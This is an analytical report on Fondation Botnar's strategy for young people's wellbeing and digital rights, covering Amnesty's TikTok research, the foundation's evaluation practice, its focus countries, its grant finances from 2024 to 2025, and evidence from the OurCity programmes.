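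Lisa Dittmer, an Amnesty researcher, writes in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?* (2026) that the Commission's findings "closely echo" Amnesty's research. They do, but two investigations of the same feed could easily reach the same result independently. Martin reports that the Commission spent two and a half years developing its own methods, obtained internal TikTok documents, and analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists and psychiatrists. Amnesty had asked the Commission to take the French findings into account and may well have influenced it, but there is no public evidence of how much.

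Amnesty's influence is easier to trace in France. Members of parliament cited reports by Amnesty and others when they called for a criminal inquiry into TikTok, and prosecutors opened one in November 2025, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *France*. But bereaved families had been taking TikTok to court since 2023, so Amnesty was one of several sources of pressure.

The last step, an improvement in young people's lives, remains undocumented. Any early benefit is likely to go to teenagers in Europe and Alabama, although Amnesty did much of its original research with young people in Kenya and the Philippines. A change that TikTok made for Europe might spread, but Amnesty notes that the company stopped targeting advertisements at younger users in Europe while still allowing it elsewhere. Fondation Botnar is also cautious about results. *Stories of change*, its review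 of 2025, gives lessons on partnerships, obstacles to participation, youth-led research and flexibility from the programme's first phase, but names no company or regulator that changed course.

### Does governance decide who gains?

Some benefits, such as the drop in antibiotic prescribing in the ePOCT+ trial, do not depend on new rules. The foundation's premise is more convincing for a product like TikTok, whose owner earns money from the attention its feed captures and so has a weak incentive to fix the feed. It is also more convincing about how benefits are shared, since a company has little reason to serve people who cannot pay.

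A more serious difficulty is that governments can themselves violate young people's rights. The foundation wants governments to pass enforceable rules on matters such as content moderation. Yet RIGHTS Click has itself documented how the state in the Philippines targets young activists online, and JURIST's *Amnesty International calls for children to be included in youth digital rights* (2026) mentions internet shutdowns in Delhi and cyber-intimidation in Kenya. Such governments could use new powers over online content against the same young people. The foundation presumably relies on the phrase "human rights-based" to address this, because human rights law binds governments as well as companies. But the strategy does not explain what the foundation would do in a country whose government wants these powers but rejects the limits human rights law places on them.

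Governments may also respond to evidence of harm by banning teenagers from social media instead of making platforms change. Dittmer writes that most EU member states have turned towards such bans, which Amnesty considers a setback because they restrict children and leave the platforms as they are. Research showing that a feed harms 13-year-olds supports a ban about as well as a redesign of the feed, and the researchers have little control over which one a government chooses.

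There is little sign yet that young people have gained a place in these decisions. In August 2026 Amnesty was still arguing that governments failed to protect children online partly because they left young people out of policymaking. It pointed to an international coalition on children's rights and AI, started a month earlier without input from "a single child", as JURIST reports.

### Could the foundation find out that it was wrong?

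A funder that rejects the idea that cause and effect are predictable can always blame a disappointing result on complexity. The foundation guards against this with a learning and evaluation system that collects evidence at three levels.

- For each project or investment, the partner organisations monitor whether they are reaching their goals, with occasional independent evaluations. The foundation does not prescribe methods but insists on "a certain level of reliability and data quality".
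- For each portfolio, meaning all the projects under a theme, the foundation asks whether they add up to the changes it wants, and whether some projects are missing or not contributing.
- For young people's wellbeing overall, it combines the partners' evidence with independent evaluations and young people's own accounts.

At the third level, the foundation is more interested in contribution than attribution. Attribution means showing that a project caused a change, and ideally how much of it, while contribution only requires showing that the project was one of the causes. Fondation Botnar writes that it is "not only aspiring to prove the attribution" of changes to its projects, and that it wants to know whether wellbeing is changing and how far its funding contributed.

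This standard is reasonable for work like RIGHTS Click, because nobody can rerun the Commission's investigation without Amnesty's reports. A project can also fail it. An evaluator could ask officials when they decided to examine the feed and which evidence they used. If they had settled on their approach before reading Amnesty's research, the case for a contribution would be weak. Evaluators could test other parts of the chain with a comparison group, for example by checking whether teenagers who had digital literacy lessons handle their data differently from those who did not.

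The foundation also says it uses the results for "confirming or disconfirming our hypotheses", but the strategy does not list the hypotheses or the results that would count against them. It has no baselines or numerical targets for the digital theme. Projects report the changes they have made, the foundation sorts these by the changes it hoped for, and it then commissions studies to strengthen the evidence on what the projects reported. This process will find successes more easily than failures or side effects, since most of the information comes from organisations that depend on the foundation's money.

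A single project can visibly fail, but it is hard to say what would show that the strategy as a whole was mistaken. The foundation could largely fix this, without adopting a linear model, by publishing a short list of hypotheses and the evidence that would lead it to drop each one.

### The eight focus countries

The strategy concentrates the foundation's work on cities and digital technology in eight focus countries: Colombia, Ecuador, Ghana, Indonesia, Romania, Senegal, Tanzania and Vietnam. The strategy includes no reasons for the choice, but Fondation Botnar says on its website that it considered its existing networks in each country, its experience with the strategy's themes there, and outside indicators such as youth collectives, digital adoption and urbanisation rates. The foundation also supports child rights research in Israel and the Occupied Palestinian Territories, and scientific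 research in Switzerland.

These criteria favour countries where the foundation already has partners, which is sensible for a funder that wants long relationships. But none of the named criteria measures how badly off young people are, although the 2018 list included their needs. Digital adoption is an odd indicator for a strategy concerned with unequal access if it favours countries where more people are already online.

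Tanner and Schulze wrote that the revised strategy would focus on "fewer geographies". Its eight countries were all among the eleven that the foundation named in 2018, and India, Egypt and Morocco are no longer included. The 2020 call for frontier technology still used the longer list, but the foundation may have stopped treating some of the three as priorities before 2024, so it is less certain how much the 2024 strategy itself changed.

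The foundation also supports work in places not on the list. RIGHTS Click works in Argentina, Kenya and the Philippines, and in 2024 the foundation was still funding a project on safe public spaces in four cities in Rajasthan, India.

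## Putting the strategy into practice, 2025 to 2026: countries, money and evidence

Andrea Studer became chief executive in September 2024, soon after the foundation released its strategy. The foundation spent much of 2025 working out how to implement the strategy, which it called "refinement and consolidation". During this time it reviewed its earlier work and approved few large grants.

### From projects to portfolios to local ecosystems

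In Fondation Botnar's *From alignment to momentum*, an interview from the end of 2025, Studer said the strategy meant thinking "beyond individual projects and toward coherent portfolios". The projects within a theme, such as mental health, should achieve more together than they would separately.

The plans for 2026 go further and join up the themes. Fondation Botnar's *Looking forward* describes local "ecosystems", networks of public bodies, companies, charities, researchers and young people with a shared purpose. By late November 2026, according to the foundation's *How we work*, its work started with cities and these ecosystems. The foundation would draw on its experience in the four themes, but priorities would differ from city to city.

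The foundation argues that young people do not experience education, health and digital access separately, which fits its relational view of wellbeing. The plan resembles the Learning Hubs of 2018, but with a larger role for young people and less emphasis on technology.

Local ecosystems suit some of the foundation's aims better than others. A city council can redesign a street or give young people a say in its budget, but it cannot do much about a social media feed or an AI model. National governments, the European Union and technology companies set the rules for those. The 2024 case for AI depends on better governance, so the foundation would need to keep working at these levels too. It still lists Transform Health, the coalition on health data, as a global initiative. But once the themes merge, outsiders will find it harder to see how much money goes to digital governance.

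### Indonesia and Vietnam

In July 2026 Fondation Botnar still listed all eight focus countries on its website. By late November it described itself as "increasingly concentrated in selected countries in Africa and Latin America", alongside its long-standing work in Romania. The new description does not mention Indonesia or Vietnam, the two Asian countries on the list.

This suggests that the foundation's work in Asia will shrink, but it does not seem to have announced that it is leaving either country. According to Fondation Botnar's 2024 annual report, *Our Year*, the board approved two grants in Vietnam that year, which total USD 3.8 million and run to 2027 and 2028. A USD 1.4 million grant for public participation in Indonesia runs to 2028, and a mental health programme that includes both countries runs to 2029. In 2025 the foundation gave an Indonesian organisation CHF 50,000 to develop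 a grant, and invested in start-ups in both countries. It could let the existing projects finish without replacing them, or renew some of them.

Fondation Botnar's *OurCity* presents the OurCity programme's networks as a possible base for "new country-based ecosystem programmes". The programme's five cities are in Tanzania, Ghana, Colombia, Ecuador and Romania, which matches the foundation's new geographic description. Senegal has no OurCity city, so its place among the "selected countries" is not assured.

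A move away from Asia would be a substantial change. According to the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that tracks development finance, the foundation's cross-border funding was USD 53.2 million in 2024. Africa received 28.7% of this and Asia 28.0%, while 22.6% was not tied to a region, which leaves at most 21% for Latin America. The most notable recipients were Colombia (13.9%), Vietnam (11.8%) and India (8.5%), though India is not a focus country.

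The pattern was different in 2022, when Africa received 38.8% and Latin America 26.4%, according to the OECD. The main recipients that year included Zambia, which is also not a focus country. The concentration announced in 2026 would partly restore this earlier pattern. It might also send more money to the least developed countries, whose share fell from 19.2% in 2022 to 9.3% in 2024. But single years can mislead, because a few large payments can change these percentages a lot.

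### Where the money went

Fondation Botnar books a grant in full when its board approves it, even if the money goes out over several years. For example, the board approved CHF 8 million for the World Health Organization in 2024, so the full amount counts towards that year. The partnership began in May 2025, according to the foundation's *2025 at a glance*. Existing programmes can therefore be busy even in a year with few approvals.

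The figures below come from *Our Year* and Fondation Botnar's *Annual report 2025*.

| CHF million | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Funding contributions booked | 54.5 | 39.3 |
| New grants on the published list | 55 (17 grants) | 8.6 (18 grants) |
| Venture philanthropy investments | 3.4 (14 companies) | 4.0 (17 companies) |
| Still owed to the immune engineering institute at year-end | 746.2 | 757.7 |
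| Still owed on all other grants at year-end | 192.6 | 128.5 |

New grants fell by more than four-fifths, but payments did not. The foundation owed CHF 192.6 million on grants outside the institute at the start of 2025, added about CHF 8 million during the year and owed CHF 128.5 million at the end. It must have paid out roughly CHF 72 million, unless it cancelled some grants or exchange rates reduced their value in francs. At that rate, with so few new approvals, the remaining commitments would run out in about two years.

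In July 2026 Fondation Botnar still wrote that it had offered CHF 60 million a year since 2019. Its new grants and venture investments totalled about CHF 58 million in 2024, but only CHF 12.6 million in 2025.

#### The immune engineering institute

The Botnar Institute of Immune Engineering accounts for CHF 31.1 million of the CHF 39.3 million booked in 2025. The foundation has committed CHF 900 million to this independent institute in Basel, which studies the immune systems of children and young people to develop new tests and treatments. It is unclear whether the CHF 31.1 million is in addition to the CHF 900 million or an accounting adjustment to its value.

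At the end of 2025 the foundation owed the institute nearly six times as much as it owed on all other grants combined. This is consistent with the strategy, which lists biomedical research as one of its two areas. But most of the strategy is about rights, cities, participation and digital governance, so a reader could easily misjudge where most of the money is going. The institute's work could eventually benefit children in many countries through new medicines and tests, but these have little to do with the theory of change for digital technology.

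Fondation Botnar's *Research for improving young people's health and wellbeing* (2025) summarises an independent review of 31 research grants made since 2016. Excluding two large grants to the Basel Research Centre for Child Health, they were worth CHF 49.3 million. The researchers produced 200 publications and contributed to 71 tools, products and services, and work funded by 45% of the grants moved to the next stage of development. But most of the grants ended at proof of concept, and only one covered putting a finished product into use. Very few of the research teams influenced policy or legislation.

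Most of the money had gone to institutions in Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. The foundation concluded that funders who want more research led from the Global South have to design their funding calls to achieve that. Yet it now concentrates its biomedical funding on two institutes in Basel. These institutes can form partnerships elsewhere, but their location makes it harder for the foundation to follow its own advice.

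#### How much of it is digital?

Only one of the 18 grants listed for 2025 is clearly about digital technology, and none of the titles mentions AI. The digital grant provides CHF 348,964 to make digital services more accessible to people with disabilities in Morocco, which is outside the eight focus countries. The largest grant, CHF 5.0 million for child rights work at Palestinian universities, is more than half the total. Seven are small sums for developing future grants, so they may be a better guide to later funding than to the foundation's work in 2025.

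The foundation mentions AI in its description of only one of the 17 start-ups, Huna, a Brazilian company that uses it with blood tests to detect cancer early. Three others sell digital skills courses, internet access or a mix of clinics and telehealth. Six more run platforms for services such as medical financing, deliveries or early access to wages. Under a strict definition, four of the 17 are digital investments, and a looser definition that includes the platforms raises the count to ten.

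The investments also match the foundation's focus countries poorly. Fondation Botnar's *Our Year* describes venture philanthropy as investing in start-ups "in our focus countries", but nine of the 17 companies in 2025 had no focus country among their main countries of operation. Six of these nine worked mainly in India and received about a third of the money.

The 2024 list was more digital. At least five of its 17 grants, worth about USD 7.3 million, were for digital tools or technology education. Four of the five seem to continue projects from Fit4Future, a programme that used digital technology, data and AI in health, education and cities from 2020 to 2024. One of the four, a job marketplace in Colombia, placed half its participants in work, and the foundation reports that they earned nearly twice as much as people in other employment programmes. This is encouraging, but the programmes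 may have recruited quite different people.

Neither list includes a grant whose title mentions AI or digital rights. This is limited evidence of neglect, because older commitments continue. RIGHTS Click, the partnership with Amnesty International, runs to 2028. Transform Health's grant covers 2024 to 2026, so whether the foundation renews it would show more about its priorities than the short 2025 list does.

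### OurCity and the evidence on participation

OurCity is the foundation's most sustained attempt to give young people a part in running their cities. Fondation Botnar's *Evaluation of OurCity Backbone* (2024) sets out the programme's design. After choosing a city, the foundation spends up to three years building trust and funding small projects, then up to five years expanding the programme and up to four more withdrawing its direct funding. In each city, a "backbone" organisation brings the partners together, trains them and manages the foundation's money.

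The work differs considerably between the five cities:

- **Tanga, Tanzania (since 2019):** Projects include a science and technology park, a digital city observatory and training in digital skills. The city council is eventually meant to take over, according to Devex's *A city-wide approach to youth-based philanthropy in Tanzania*. Before the foundation funded a road safety project there, almost 40% of primary schools had had at least one child injured on the roads within a year. Amend's *Safe and Healthy Journeys to School for Children and Adolescents in Tanga* reports that the project created safe zones around 11 schools.
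- **Cluj-Napoca, Romania (since 2020):** The programme has worked on education, health, the arts and civic life. Three grants from 2024 and 2025, worth EUR 1.6 million together, support a youth development strategy, the city's youth federation and the next stage of OurCluj.
- **Barranquilla, Colombia (since 2022):** In 2024, 120 young leaders started more than 15 projects, and about 200 people from different organisations helped design strategies for the city. The foundation approved a further USD 3.9 million for 2024 to 2027.
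- **Manta, Ecuador (since 2022):** The programme involved 900 young people in 2024, produced the city's first report on the situation of its youth and gave seed money to six youth-led projects.
- **Koforidua, Ghana (since 2023):** Four youth-led organisations received grants over several years. The programme and the municipal assembly set up a platform where young people can question the authorities, and young people's demands went into a manifesto.

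Most of this describes activity, such as how many people attended or how many projects began, and does not show whether a city made different decisions as a result. S²Cities, another of the foundation's city programmes, reports that 91.3% of participants felt empowered, but this does not show whether anyone in authority listened to them. Streets for Kids, which the foundation also funds, reports a more concrete result, a 36% fall in traffic speeds at its project in Cuenca, Ecuador.

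#### What the evaluations found

In August 2024 the foundation invited evaluators to study the first phase in Koforidua, with a budget of about CHF 60,000. It asked them to find out whether the programme reached the full range of young people in the city, whether there were early signs of better wellbeing, and whether the foundation's own rules got in the way. It also asked them to examine how local people saw the backbone organisation, STAR Ghana Foundation, which came from outside the city.

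The foundation did not expect an experimental design, which is reasonable for a programme still building trust in a single city. The final report was due in May 2025, but no public copy seems to exist.

Fondation Botnar's *Key insights*, the foundation's lessons from 2025, includes some of the findings in general terms. The foundation's evaluations found that local intermediaries were valuable, but that problems could arise when their mandates or roles were unclear. A passage about "locally rooted organisations" includes Koforidua as an example, although the foundation had described the backbone organisation there, STAR Ghana, as external to the city. Both descriptions can be true because STAR Ghana is a Ghanaian organisation, but the evaluation was meant to establish, among other things, whether an outsider can do this job well.

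The most important lesson is the foundation's finding that participation "does not automatically translate into influence". Young people in OurCity, RIGHTS Click and another city programme reported more confidence, leadership skills and recognition. But young people's involvement could easily stay limited to activities without shaping decisions, and underserved groups were still often left out.

This candid finding weakens a link in the 2024 theory of change, which relies on young people to press governments and companies for better rules. The foundation concludes that participation works best when it has enough money and is part of formal procedures. Koforidua's accountability platform is one such procedure. The foundation says that Tanga and Koforidua have made youth participation an established municipal practice, though one that needs further support. A better test would compare what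 young people asked for with what the city then budgeted and built, and repeat the comparison after the foundation's money stops.

### The participation framework of 2025

In August 2025 the foundation announced a framework for involving young people in its work. Studer (2025), in *International Youth Day 2025*, described three forms of participation. In consultative participation, an organisation asks young people and others for their views. In collaborative participation, young people share decisions with adults. In youth-led participation, young people set their own agenda. The foundation and its partners can choose or combine these forms to suit the situation.

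Fondation Botnar's *Learning from participatory programmes with young people* (2024) had already listed almost the same three forms. The framework adds a firmer basis in human rights and the aims of changing unequal power relations and holding those in authority to account.

Studer bases the commitment on Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which gives children the right to express their views and have adults take them seriously. This is a strong basis for younger participants, but the convention generally covers only people under 18. The foundation works mainly with people aged 10 to 24, and the Koforidua programme accepts people up to 35. For many participants, the right to take part therefore needs another basis, such as citizens' general right to take part in public affairs.

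The framework clarifies who should decide what, which should help expose projects that call themselves collaborative but only consult. It does less to address the problem the foundation found in 2025, because a youth group can run its own project from start to finish and still have no effect on the city council. But consultation can change a policy if officials have to respond to what they hear.

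### From digital health to young people's rights online

Fondation Botnar writes that in 2025 it consolidated its experience in digital health and "shifted our focus towards broader youth rights and wellbeing". Siddhartha Jha, who had presented the case for AI in 2018, was listed as "AI & Digital Innovation Lead" in 2024 and "Portfolio Manager: Digital" a year later. A job title is weak evidence, but the change is consistent with this shift. The foundation's description of OurCity changed similarly. In 2024 it said the programme used digital technologies to improve young people's wellbeing, but its current summary does not mention digital technologies.

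The health projects were doing well when the shift came. Fondation Botnar's *Refining the path to impact with and for young people* reports that Afya-Tek, which connects community health workers, drug shops and clinics in Tanzania, had more than 255,000 registered users in 2024 and was part of the national health system. Zanzibar's government committed about USD 600,000 to community health that year, up from USD 2,000 in 2023. This was about a fifth of the annual running cost that the health ministry had calculated for the islands' digital health programme.

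Work on governing data and AI in health was also advancing. Transform Health had drafted a model law on health data for governments to adapt, with contributions from more than 1,000 people. It was also helping to develop digital health regulations in Kenya and Ecuador. HealthAI, the agency for AI regulation in health, started a network with 189 representatives from more than 50 countries. These steps are useful, but the model law will matter only if countries adopt and enforce something like it.

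The shift makes sense because many of the digital risks young people face have nothing to do with health care. But it moves the foundation away from the field where it has its best evidence, including the ePOCT+ trial, towards one where results are harder to measure. The shift is also incomplete. Two of the three lessons the foundation drew from its digital work in 2025 build on its earlier work in health. They were that digital health helps extend health coverage and that responsible data governance protects people's rights.

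Generative AI is missing from this broader agenda. The foundation does not seem to have published anything in 2025 or 2026 about how young people use chatbots or other generative AI, or about how these tools should be regulated. Its partners may be working on the subject, and HealthAI deals with AI in health more generally. But the 2024 strategy already mentioned GPT-4 and its successors, and chatbots bear directly on two of its other themes, because students can use them for schoolwork and young people can turn to them when they are lonely or distressed. The foundation funds mental health, public education and digital rights, so it is well placed to study both uses.
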